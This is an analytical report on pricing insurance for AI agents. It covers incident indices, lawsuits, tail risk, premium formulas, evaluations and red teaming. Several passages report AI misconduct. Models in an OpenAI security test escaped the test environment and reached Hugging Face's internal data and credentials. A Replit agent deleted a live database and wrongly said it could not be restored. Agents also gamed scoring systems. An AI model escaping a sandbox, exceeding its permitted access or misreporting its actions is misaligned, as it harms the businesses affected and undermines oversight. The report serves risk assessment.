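AIUC's usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the total text AI models process, and business spending on access to the models. AIUC counted business spending twice because the other four series mostly reflect consumers.

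AIUC combined the series by dividing each one by its 2023 value and averaging the results. For example, if incident reports had doubled and lawsuits had tripled, an index of those two series would be 2.5. By 2025 the full incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Incidents had therefore risen almost fourfold, but incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level (3.77 / 19.26). Incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew about 4.5-fold.

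AIUC tested this result by leaving out one series at a time. The ratio ended at 11.2% of its starting level without ChatGPT's users and at 30.9% without the AI Incident Database, with every other version in between. AIUC then left out every pair of series, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. In the exception, which left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, the incident index rose to 145.8 times its starting value. Trout and colleagues attribute this to missing data, since OpenAI and Anthropic published very little for 2023. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the result depends on including either press reports or lawsuits in the index.

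These tests can't correct for failures that none of the series count. Businesses have good reason not to disclose AI failures, and Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing, which would make the fall look too steep. The total text processed also makes the fall look too steep, because newer models use far more text to reason through a task. The company figures, by contrast, are biased upward, because they rise when a company looks harder for misuse and include harms that it prevented.

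A bigger problem for an insurer of AI agents is that the index counts banned accounts. A ban usually means that someone tried to misuse a chatbot, which has little to do with errors such as an agent paying the wrong supplier. The ratio would also fall if millions more people used chatbots for homework without trouble, even if agents became no safer.

The size of the fall also depends on which series AIUC compares. Incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over two years while business spending on models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar spent fell to 8.7% of their starting level. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the moderation figures per message fell only to 87.5% of their starting level. Trout and colleagues think better detection may be hiding a larger improvement at OpenAI.

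The broker WTW found that incidents grew more slowly, by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026). The findings conflict less than they seem to, because doubling in two years means growth of a little over 40% a year. Most of the faster growth in AIUC's index comes from OpenAI's figures. Without them, incidents rose about 2.5-fold over the two years instead of 3.8-fold.

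Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional, not definitive, and note that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. AI use has probably grown faster than reported incidents, but how much faster is very uncertain. Insurers also can't use the index to determine whether agents in particular have become safer.

### Which of the two numbers matters to an insurer

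The fourfold rise in incidents matters most to an insurer whose premiums don't depend on how much its customers use AI. Suppose such an insurer's customers had ten AI losses of $50,000 each in 2023, and $700,000 of its premiums covered these with a margin. If losses rose at the rate in AIUC's rounded figures, its customers would have 40 such losses in 2025, costing $2 million. If the insurer still collected $700,000 for the risk, it would lose $1.3 million that year, even though AI had become much safer per use.

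If the insurer charged by usage instead, the 80% fall would matter more. At the 2023 rate, its premiums would have grown about 20-fold to $14 million. It could cut that rate by 80%, collect $2.8 million, and still keep the same percentage of premiums as margin.

Premiums for silent coverage can stay the same while a company's AI use grows. Insurers commonly base business premiums on revenue or headcount, and neither has to change when a company gives its agents 20 times as much work. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that premiums also depend on AI usage. Companies that work with AIUC have told it that usage tends to jump when they move an AI system from a pilot into everyday work, which could easily happen between renewals.

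Neither number accounts for the cost of each incident. If the average loss had grown fivefold over the same two years, the cost per unit of use would be unchanged, and total losses would be 20 times as large.

### The cases behind the claim that losses are growing

Trout and colleagues trace how the worst losses from AI have grown, starting with Air Canada's chatbot in 2022, followed by a defamation suit against Google and, recently, suits over deaths. The sums are not directly comparable because some are amounts plaintiffs demanded and others are amounts they were awarded.

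In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, over a refund policy its chatbot had invented. The case is important because the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, but the loss was tiny.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. It alleges that Google's AI showed people searching for the company a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued it. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had backed out after seeing the claim. Wolf River seeks at least $110 million, and PYMNTS described the suit as still pending in July 2026.

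Wolf River's defamation claim against Google is unusually strong because of the evidence that it lost business. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, said the company claims to have "the receipts", which many libel victims lack, according to Futurism. Wolf River is also probably not a public figure, so it would need to prove only that Google was negligent. It is seeking $110 million, but a court could award much less or nothing. Trout and colleagues put the contracts it lost at tens of millions of dollars.

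Courts have let similar claims go ahead without deciding who is right. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). A court in Munich went further, ordering Google to stop spreading false claims in its AI search summaries and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal (Connor, Deutsche Welle).

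The wrongful death suits could cost more. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed claims over a user's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Character.AI and Google have settled several suits over harm to users since January 2026. *Raine v. OpenAI* began in August 2025, and California courts have since combined about a dozen related suits into one proceeding.

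Trout and colleagues estimate that such cases could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars, because the defendants are rich and the people who died were young. An insurer might not owe all of that. The family in *Raine* also seeks punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct, and California generally doesn't let insurers pay those.

In the remaining example, a Replit agent deleted a live database, and no cost has been published. The customer, Jason Lemkin, wrote at the time that the agent had said the data couldn't be restored, but that restoring it had worked.

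| Case | Sum claimed | Sum awarded | Sum paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Part of an air fare | About C$812 | No payment reported |
| Wolf River Electric against Google | At least $110 million | None as of July 2026 | None as of July 2026 |
| Suits against Character.AI and Google over harm to users | Varies | None reported | Settlements of undisclosed size |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Compensation and punitive damages | None reported | None reported |
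| Replit's deleted database | No suit reported | None | No insurance payment reported |

The apparent growth from C$812 to $110 million comes from comparing an amount awarded with an amount demanded. Large cases also take longer to resolve, so recent years will always contain more large claims that no court has yet reduced or rejected than earlier ones.

### Large AI losses that agents did not cause

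Most of these cases also involve AI systems that only produced text. Air Canada's chatbot answered a question, Google's search feature wrote a summary, and the wrongful death suits are about conversations. Replit's system is the only one in the table that acted on its own, and its case is the only one with no monetary figure for the loss. The cases are reasonable evidence that liability for text produced by AI is growing, but much weaker evidence that liability for agents' actions is.

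Trout and colleagues also mention cases of AI practising law without a licence. One article they cite is a *New York Times* story about invented material in a leading law firm's court filing. In that case, a lawyer made a mistake while using a tool, and lawyers already buy insurance for their mistakes.

In the $25 million Arup fraud, criminals used deepfakes to deceive a human employee, who sent the money. Chubb similarly calls a payroll fraud that uses a faked voice "still a crime loss". Insurers could learn from Arup how convincing deepfakes have become, but very little about how often a payment agent makes mistakes.

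Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which didn't involve agents either, is far larger than anything in the table. An AI company can owe that much, and insurance may cover little of it. Anthropic is reportedly paying part of the settlement from its own funds, although EconoFact says the amount is unclear.

A suit against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, could also mislead readers because it uses "agent" in the legal sense of anyone who acts on another's behalf. In July 2024 a California court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be an agent of the employers that used its software. This doesn't mean that the software planned and acted alone. Li reports that in May 2025 the case won approval to proceed as a nationwide collective action. It could therefore become expensive even if each applicant lost little, since one screening tool assessed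 many people.

Li's examples of real agent failures have much less obvious costs. In one, an agent deleted an inbox. In another, an OpenClaw agent escalated its user's dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened an investigation. In both cases it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, so even an insurer that received a claim might struggle to record the cause.

### How many lawsuits and claims there have been

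Trout and colleagues write that US consumers filed some 800 AI suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. They credit the news site The Information. Other counts are much lower:

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 800 | Suits by US consumers, filed in 2025 | Trout and colleagues, citing The Information |
| Over 700 | All US suits related to generative AI, 2020 to 2025 | Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo |
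| More than 200 | Active cases involving AI and machine learning | Gallagher |
| 173 | Suits over generative AI or the most advanced models, filed from 2023 to 2025 | AIUC's incident index |

The Information's figure of 800 AI suits in 2025, up 140% from the year before, may be a running total that someone mistook for one year's filings. If all 800 were filed in 2025, there were about 333 in 2024 and 1,133 over the two years. Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo found just over 700 in six years, according to Risk & Insurance. They also found that filings grew 137% in the last of those years, close to the 140% that The Information reported. The Information could also have used a broader definition of an AI suit.

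AIUC's own count is smaller still. AIUC started with 415 entries in the George Washington University database, removed four duplicates, and kept the 217 that mentioned relevant technology, of which 173 dated from 2023 to 2025. The yearly number roughly tripled over that period. Lawsuits are rising quickly in every count that shows a trend, so the increase is much more certain than the total number of lawsuits.

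Few of these suits are likely to involve agents. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo total, and copyright claims 11.2%. Personal injury claims made up 10.2%, but Risk & Insurance says these concern privacy and the misuse of personal data. Insurance Insider US's *AI litigation up 137% in 2025* also lists patents and copyright as the most common grounds, and copyright suits were prominent in the study Sellers describes. Lawsuits can also double because lawyers have found a promising legal theory, even if AI fails no more often.

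In a survey published by the broker Gallagher in February 2026, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered a loss or claim due to AI-related risks in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those. Gallagher didn't say how many insurance professionals answered or define "AI-related", so the result could include losses from deepfake fraud, biased hiring tools and runaway agents.

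The one-in-five figure is also a share of professionals, and the share of clients with an AI loss could be much lower. Suppose 100 brokers each have 50 clients, and 20 of the brokers each had one client with an AI loss. The survey result would be 20%, but only 20 of the 5,000 clients, or 0.4%, would have had a loss. If those 20 brokers each had ten such clients, the survey result would still be 20%, but the client rate would be 4%. The survey is good evidence that AI losses are reaching insurers, but insurers can't use it to estimate loss frequency for pricing.

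### Agents that left their test environments

The incidents that AI companies have disclosed since July 2026 are more relevant to insurers of agents. In the best documented one, OpenAI was testing how well models could find security weaknesses, with some of their usual restrictions relaxed. While looking for answers to the test, the models got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached internal data and login details, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models, according to *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026).

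A company in Hugging Face's position could have a cyber claim even if nothing was damaged. It would have to investigate, replace its login details and perhaps notify customers. If this work cost $600,000 and the policy had a $100,000 deductible, the insurer would owe $500,000. The claim would probably be simpler than the medical distributor's, discussed earlier, because here an outsider entered the system without permission.

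The insurer would also have a better chance of recovering its money from an AI company that announces its own agent broke in than from criminal hackers. Insurers rarely recover anything from hackers, who are hard to find and sue, but the AI company is easy to identify and may be able to pay. The cost could then pass to the AI company's liability insurers, who might ask whether relaxing the restrictions was careless. If the cost does pass to them, a growing number of break-ins by escaped agents might cost cyber insurers less than the same number of criminal attacks, and cost liability insurers more.

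Attacks by criminals using agents are a separate risk, and could affect many more businesses. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, told Snape that ransomware used to need a team, so criminals attacked only targets worth the team's time. In one recent campaign, an AI agent did most of the work after a person chose the target. If attacks require little enough human work, small businesses that criminals used to ignore become worth attacking.

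If attacks became cheaper to carry out, insurers would mainly see more claims, and the average claim could even shrink. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 small firms, and 50 a year suffer attacks costing $100,000 each, or $5 million in total. If the number of attacks rose to 200 and the average cost fell to $60,000, the total would be $12 million. Altman called the campaign "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses". The same description fits the escapes from test environments. They show that agents can cause a kind of loss nobody had priced, but they don't establish how often such losses will occur.

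### What a few large cases can show about the worst losses

Trout and colleagues see "signs of thickening tails", meaning that a larger share of AI incidents may now be extremely costly. Their cases can't establish this, even if every claimant wins in full, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents.

In the Pareto distribution, a common model of large losses, the chance that a loss exceeds an amount x is (m / x)^α, where m is the smallest loss counted. A lower α means a thicker tail, so very large losses are more likely. The largest of n losses is typically around m × n^(1/α), so it can grow either because there are more losses or because the tail is thicker.

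Suppose the smallest loss counted is $10,000 and α is 1. With 1,000 incidents a year, the largest loss is typically around $10 million. With 4,000 incidents, it is around $40 million. If instead the number of incidents stays at 1,000 and α falls from 1.25 to 1, the typical largest loss rises from about $2.5 million to $10 million. The largest loss grows about fourfold in both cases, but only in the second has the tail thickened, meaning that each incident is more likely to cause a large loss.

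AIUC's own index shows incidents rising almost fourfold in two years, so we would expect some growth in the worst losses even if the share of incidents that are very costly had not changed. To find out whether that share has grown, researchers would need the final cost of many incidents from each year, including those with small losses. The index contains no costs, and even 10,000 recorded losses would include only about ten from the most expensive 0.1%.

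The cases also come from the press, which reports a $110 million suit against Google but not a bookkeeping agent's error that cost a client $9,000. Google and OpenAI attract large claims partly because they can pay them, so the same failure at a small software company might lead to a much smaller settlement.

A better reason than these cases to expect larger losses is that businesses may give agents more authority as the agents become more capable. That would raise the largest possible loss even if mistakes became rarer, because the most an agent can lose in one step depends on what its owner lets it do. An agent that can move $5 million can lose far more in a single mistake than one that can only approve $200 refunds. Trout and colleagues also cite research finding that agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability. Before any claim arrives, insurers can check how much authority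 agents have by asking each customer for its agents' spending limits and permissions.

A thicker tail would affect some insurers more than others. An insurer that caps each policy at $2 million pays $2 million whether a customer's agent causes $10 million of damage or $40 million, not counting any legal defence costs outside the limit. The shape of the tail matters far more to the insurers that would together provide the billions of dollars in cover that Trout and colleagues want, but very few past losses are large enough to help them measure it.

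## Whether the risk can be priced without a long loss history

Insurers usually price a policy from past claims. Their actuaries estimate the expected cost by multiplying how often similar customers made claims in recent years by the average cost of a claim. If 10,000 accounting firms made 200 claims last year at an average of $60,000, the expected cost is $1,200 per firm.

Pricing from past losses works best with many claims. Under one common actuarial rule, an insurer relies fully on its own record only once it has about 1,082 claims, because the observed number then has a 90% chance of being within 5% of the expected number. An insurer with ten claims from AI agents could easily have had six or fourteen by chance.

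Actuaries also adjust for changes since the claims occurred. Suppose an insurer uses claims from 2025 to price one-year policies that it will sell throughout 2027. Losses on those policies will occur, on average, around the start of 2028, two and a half years after the middle of 2025. If claims become 5% more expensive each year, the actuary adds 13%. That may be good enough for car repairs, but an agent can change much more in that time. It can also change within the policy year, when its developer moves it to a new foundation model or the customer connects it to another system, and the insurer's record then describes an earlier version of the agent.

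Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers should price an AI agent's risk partly from tests of the current system. They point out that nuclear insurers' prices were remarkably accurate by the 1970s, despite very little data. But nuclear plants change much more slowly than agents. They estimate that the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents, so an inspector's report on a reactor stays useful for much longer than a test of an agent.

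### How quickly agents' abilities are growing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures agents by their "time horizon", the length of task at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and an agent with a two-hour horizon often finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The growth rate depends on which models it includes:

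| Models released | Time for the horizon to double | Growth over a one-year policy |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Trout and colleagues cite a doubling every four months, which is close to METR's estimate for the period since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days). Estimates for individual models are less certain. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. It had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take.

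The newest agents are even harder to measure. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR had logged no further update by 6 October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Even a perfectly measured time horizon wouldn't be enough to set a price, because it gives the length of task an agent can complete half the time, while an insurer may need to know whether the agent fails once in 100,000 tasks or once in a million. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which Metavert notes is always much shorter. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, all of them very short. Its tasks are also mostly software tasks with clear instructions, and it has found that agents do worse on messier work.

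### The proposed premium formula

Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula for the price of a policy:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

| Term | What it measures | Where the number could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The cost of a failure | AI incident records, the cost of similar human mistakes, and red teaming for the worst cases |
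| Probability | The chance of a costly failure per task | Performance evaluations, until claims records improve |
| Exposure | How much work the agent does | Usage data, such as calls to the foundation model |
| System factor | The agent's autonomy, oversight and safeguards | Questionnaires, audits and technical records |
| Sector factor | How much harm a mistake does in that industry | The insurer's knowledge of the industry's legal and financial risks |
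| Accumulation loading | The risk that one cause hits many policies | Catastrophe models |
| Profit margin | The share of the premium kept as profit | The insurer's own target |

The severity of a loss is easier to estimate than its frequency. A company faces much the same lawsuit whether a chatbot or an employee reproduces copyrighted text, so insurers can use older claims to estimate severity. Public AI incident databases are less useful because they rarely record what an incident cost.

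Suppose a company's agent performs 2 million tasks a year, with one costly failure per 200,000 tasks and a cost of $40,000 per failure. The expected annual loss is ten failures, or $400,000. The company has good safeguards, so the insurer applies a system factor of 0.8, which reduces this to $320,000. The company works in a risky industry, so a sector factor of 1.25 raises it back to $400,000. An accumulation loading of 1.3 then raises it to $520,000. If the insurer's profit margin is 20% of the premium, the premium is $520,000 / 0.8, or $650,000, which is 32.5 cents a task.

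The formula has no term for expenses. The insurer in the earlier example spent 29% of its premiums on them. At that rate, expenses on this policy would be about $190,000, more than the $130,000 margin. To cover them and still keep a 20% margin, the insurer would have to charge about $1.02 million. "Profit margin" might be meant to include expenses, but then a 20% margin would be too low for this insurer to break even.

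An insurer could also count the same safeguard twice. If it tests the agent with its safeguards switched on, the measured failure rate already reflects them, and the 0.8 factor discounts the premium for them again. Without that factor, the premium would be $812,500. If the $40,000 already comes from claims in the same risky industry, the sector factor counts the industry's risk twice and makes the premium too high.

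The premium is based on multiplying terms that include the probability of a failure and its cost, so errors in those terms multiply too. If the true failure rate is twice the estimate and each failure costs 50% more than expected, the premium should have been three times as high. Of these terms, probability has the least evidence behind it.

### Performance evaluations in place of claims

A performance evaluation measures how often a particular AI system fails under the conditions it will meet in use, unlike a benchmark, which is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Trout and colleagues suggest using evaluation results as "quasi-actuarial data". An insurer could get these results before the first claim and use them to distinguish between two agents that share a foundation model but have different safeguards.

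Costly failures are rare, which makes their rate hard to establish by testing. If an agent fails at a rate of p per task, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence after n tests without a failure. To show that the agent in the example fails less than once in 200,000 tasks, the insurer would need about 600,000 tests without a costly failure.

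| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 2 million tasks | Cost at $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 6,000 | $240 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 600 | $24 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,333 | 60 | $2.4 million |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 10 | $400,000 |

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the agent might be very safe, or it might cause 60 times the losses the insurer had assumed. The insurer needn't base its price on the worst plausible failure rate, but it can't determine from these tests which lower rate to use. If it ran 2 million tests and saw ten failures, the true rate could still be anywhere from about five to 18 failures per 2 million.

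The tests also have to differ from one another and resemble the customer's real work. Repeating the same test adds little. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running 6,000 test tasks 100 times each would provide much less evidence than running 600,000 different tasks once each. A customer whose work includes a task the agent always gets wrong could have many claims, even if another customer with the same agent has none.

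Someone must also check that a success is real. METR looks for cases in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the task, and people review the suspicious ones. METR usually takes at least one to two weeks to complete about 1,000 runs. An insurer could work faster, because paying an invoice is simpler than METR's tasks and easier for a computer to score. But even at $1 each, 600,000 tests would cost almost as much as the $650,000 premium.

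An insurer can reduce the number of tests by breaking a rare loss into more common steps. Suppose an agent picks the wrong bank account for one invoice in 1,000, and a separate check misses one wrong account in 200. Together they let through one wrong payment in 200,000. Testing the agent on about 20,000 invoices would show around 20 errors, and testing the check on 2,000 planted errors would show about ten misses. Those 22,000 tests would be enough for a rough estimate of how often a wrong payment gets through.

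The estimate is accurate only if the check catches the agent's own errors as reliably as it catches the planted ones. If the agent and the check use the same foundation model, both may get the same invoices wrong. If the check missed one in 20 of the agent's actual errors, wrong payments would be ten times as common as the insurer had calculated.

Performance evaluations are much better for pricing frequent, cheap mistakes than rare, expensive ones. An insurer offering a performance guarantee like Munich Re's could measure a fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% with a few thousand tests. Evaluations can also help an insurer rank customers. If one agent fails 30 times in 1,000 tests and another fails three times, the first is probably riskier, though neither result shows how often the agent will cause a $40,000 loss.

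### What red teaming adds and model updates undo

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn how badly it can fail. Trout and colleagues compare it to crash testing a car. Testers might try to make an agent reveal customer data or pay a stranger, and the worst result helps the insurer estimate the largest claim. Trout and colleagues also recommend testing with long exchanges, because an agent that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth attempt.

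Red teaming can prove that a large loss is possible much more easily than it can rule one out. If testers persuade a payment agent to send $2 million to a false account, the insurer knows it could face a claim of that size. If they fail after two weeks, a criminal with more time might still succeed. Red teaming also doesn't provide the probability in the formula, which depends on how often criminals try an attack as well as how often it works. An attack that works in 5% of attempts would cause five losses a year if criminals tried it 100 times and 500 if they tried it 10,000 times.

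For a system with several agents, Trout and colleagues also suggest chaos testing, in which testers introduce a fault on purpose. They might corrupt one agent's output to see whether the others detect it. This can show whether a small mistake would grow into a larger one.

A model update can make all these results outdated. Suppose a developer replaces the foundation model in the example after 600,000 clean tests. The new model may be better on average but make mistakes the old one never made, so the insurer can't assume that the earlier bound still holds. Some standards for agents require testing every quarter. Maintaining the same evidence on that schedule would take 2.4 million tests a year, more than the agent's 2 million real tasks.

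Some evidence stays useful after an agent's model is updated. If the company's bank refuses any payment above $10,000 without a manager's approval, that limit still applies when the model changes. Trout and colleagues distinguish between defences against prompt injection that try to recognise malicious text and those that separate an agent's instructions from the data it reads, such as a design called CaMeL. A sufficiently inventive attacker can get past the first kind. CaMeL's guarantees come from how developers build the system, so an insurer would have more reason to keep relying on them after an update.

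### Pricing from agents' action records

Agents usually leave a trace, a record of the tools they used and the messages they sent. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing insurance from these traces. They argue that an insurer should price each "episode", meaning one customer, one task and the actions the agent took. In their view, it can't set one price for a model, because deleting a file might be harmless in a test system and ruinous at a bank.

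Their method has three steps. Software first sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It then scores the action on whether anyone could reverse it, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happened and how clearly the agent caused it. The score for irreversibility multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. Finally, the software combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the expected claim:

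expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a claim, v is how clearly the loss can be traced to the agent, ρ is the share the customer keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the policy limit. E means the average over possible losses. If p is 1%, v is 0.9, ρ is 10% and any loss would be $100,000, a policy with a $10,000 deductible and a $50,000 limit would pay at most $50,000 before adjusting for p, v and ρ. After those adjustments, the expected claim is $405.

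The premium adds a charge for the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, which Trout and colleagues' simpler formula does not do directly. One agent might cause ten failures of $40,000 in an average year, while another has a 1% chance of a single $40 million loss. Both have an expected loss of $400,000, so the simpler formula would give them the same premium if the other factors matched. But the average loss in the worst 5% of years would be about $680,000 for the first agent and $8 million for the second, so the insurer needs much more capital for the second.

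Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 synthetic episodes, covering four types of customer and four types of task, and on 1,000 real traces from coding agents. On the synthetic episodes, a single price for everyone was wrong by an average of $17,700 per episode. Pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000.

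Better prices didn't prevent losses, so Xu and colleagues also used the traces to decide when to stop an agent or ask a person to review its work. On the real traces, this cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to $3,100. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same result but had to review 51.3% of episodes, compared with 18.8% for the trace-based method.

The 1,000 traces record real behaviour, but Xu and colleagues calculated the losses with their own rules, using 31 public cases to set the dollar amounts. A price based on the same information as those rules will naturally match the calculated losses better than a single price does. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by the rules, which suggests the rules are sensible, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the size of the losses. They describe their results as evidence about which policies work better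 than others, not as final insurance rates.

The risk score was only moderately good at identifying failures. On 5,000 traces from coding agents, it rated a failed run riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model reached 68%, but Xu and colleagues prefer the simpler score because an insurer can explain it to a customer.

An insurer also has to set its price before it sees the actions it is insuring. Xu and colleagues would use completed traces to set the premium, and the trace of the task in progress only to trigger a review under rules agreed in advance. This works if future tasks resemble past ones. They show mathematically that the number of past episodes an insurer needs grows with the number of features it must track in the traces. An agent that only processes refunds has a limited set of actions, so an insurer could eventually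 collect enough examples. They conclude that an unrestricted general-purpose agent is not insurable on its own, because its past work may be little help in predicting what it does next.

### Insuring one task at a time

Insurers could also deal with an agent that changes during the year by covering it for a much shorter period. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for insuring single tasks, with different treatment depending on whether the agent needs access to the customer's money before anyone can check the result.

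If an agent only produces something, such as a report, a third party can hold the customer's fee in escrow until the work passes an agreed check, and return it if the work fails. Escrow is not enough if the agent needs money to trade with, such as $10,000, because it could lose the money before anyone evaluates the work. For these tasks, an underwriter can offer cover for a premium and ask the agent's provider to put up collateral. If the task fails, the provider loses the collateral and the underwriter pays the rest.

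In Hua and colleagues' simulation, the collateral rises with the estimated chance of failure, and the premium depends on what the collateral doesn't cover:

premium = chance of failure × uncovered amount × (1 + loading)

Suppose an agent handles a $1,000 payment with a 10% chance of failure, and its provider puts up $300. With a 20% loading for costs and profit, the premium is 0.1 × $700 × 1.2, or $84.

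Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 tasks with an average failure rate of 15%. Customers bought cover if they expected to lose more than the premium, and providers became less willing to participate as the collateral rose. With no loading and perfect estimates of risk, customers bought cover for 44.6% of tasks and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. With a 10% loading, it ended with a $3,419 surplus. With a 100% loading, customers bought cover for 12.6% of tasks and their losses fell by 24%.

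Mistakes in estimating risk mattered much more than the loading. When the underwriter recognised none of the risky tasks, cover looked cheap and purchases rose to 82% of tasks. The underwriter ended up $67,483 in debt. Strong sales of a new AI policy could therefore mean that its price is too low.

Hua and colleagues did not try to match real failure rates, and their 15% failure rate is 30,000 times the rate in the earlier premium example. An underwriter would learn the failure rate quickly if one task in seven failed, but very slowly if one in 200,000 did. Insuring single tasks lets an underwriter change its price as soon as an agent changes, but the underwriter still has to know the new risk. Hua and colleagues agree that the main obstacle is modelling risk, not handling payments.

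The broker Lockton warned in November that transactions carried out by agents themselves could require different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). Suppose agents at two companies each prepare 100 wrong payments a year, each of $5,000. At the first company, an employee with time to check the payments might catch 90 of the wrong ones, leaving $50,000 of losses. At the second, the agent works so fast that the employee approves nearly everything and catches only ten, leaving $450,000 of losses. Both companies could truthfully tell an insurer that a person must approve every payment.

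An insurer could assess how well people review an agent's work by asking how often they reject or correct it, as Trout and colleagues recommend. A very low rejection rate might mean that the agent is excellent or that nobody is really checking, so the insurer would also need to plant errors and see how many the reviewers catch.

### Adverse selection

An insurer that can't tell safe customers from risky ones may lose the safest, as in the earlier example of firms with expected losses of $2,000 and $10,000. The problem can worsen each time the insurer corrects its price. Suppose it has four equal-sized groups of customers, with expected losses of $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000 a year per customer. Each customer will pay up to 10% more than its own expected loss. Ignoring expenses, the insurer charges everyone the average, $5,000.

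The two safest groups leave, because they would pay at most $2,200 and $4,400. The remaining customers' expected losses average $7,000, so the insurer raises its price to that. The third group would pay only $6,600 and leaves too. The insurer ends up charging $8,000 to the riskiest group, and three-quarters of the market has no cover. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, low-risk customers also left when everyone paid the same price, and financial firms made up a growing share of those who stayed.

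Agents are especially prone to this because similar products can carry very different risks. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of comparable ability and age. The results varied widely, apparently because the companies had different safeguards. An insurer that asked only which kind of model a customer used would have missed these differences.

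However, adverse selection requires customers to know more about their risk than the insurer does. Deloitte's 2026 survey suggests that many businesses don't understand their own agents well. If customers in the example couldn't tell which of the four groups they were in, they might all accept the $5,000 price. The danger of adverse selection grows as companies gain experience with their agents, because they learn of near misses that their insurers don't know about. Jia and colleagues found that demand was strongest among firms with severe failures, which suggests that some customers already have this advantage.

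Testing can reduce a customer's information advantage over the insurer, but only if the insurer sees the bad results as well as the good ones. If customers can run ten evaluations and submit the best, the riskiest have the most reason to do so. To prevent this, the insurer could choose the tester or ask for every result from the past year. Trout and colleagues also propose lower premiums for customers that give evaluators deeper access to their systems. A customer that refuses might be hiding a weak system, or it might have a good reason to protect confidential data.

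### Charging by usage

Charging by usage would deal with one source of adverse selection. If a light user and a heavy user both pay $100,000, the light user has more reason to drop the insurance. Trout and colleagues compare usage data to the driving data that some motor insurers collect with devices installed in cars. They want foundation model providers to supply the usage data so that customers don't have to report it.

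The number of calls to a model is a poor measure of risk on its own. Suppose two companies each run 2 million tasks a year. One company's agent writes 2 million summaries, while the other's writes 1.9 million and makes 100,000 payments. If only payments cause $40,000 losses, the first company should pay almost nothing for that risk, but a flat charge of 32.5 cents a task would cost each company $650,000.

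The other data Trout and colleagues list would be more useful. A provider may be able to tell an insurer how often an agent moves money, changes an outside system or runs code, and whether the customer has turned off a safety filter. It could also report which model version the agent uses, so the insurer would know when its test results no longer applied.

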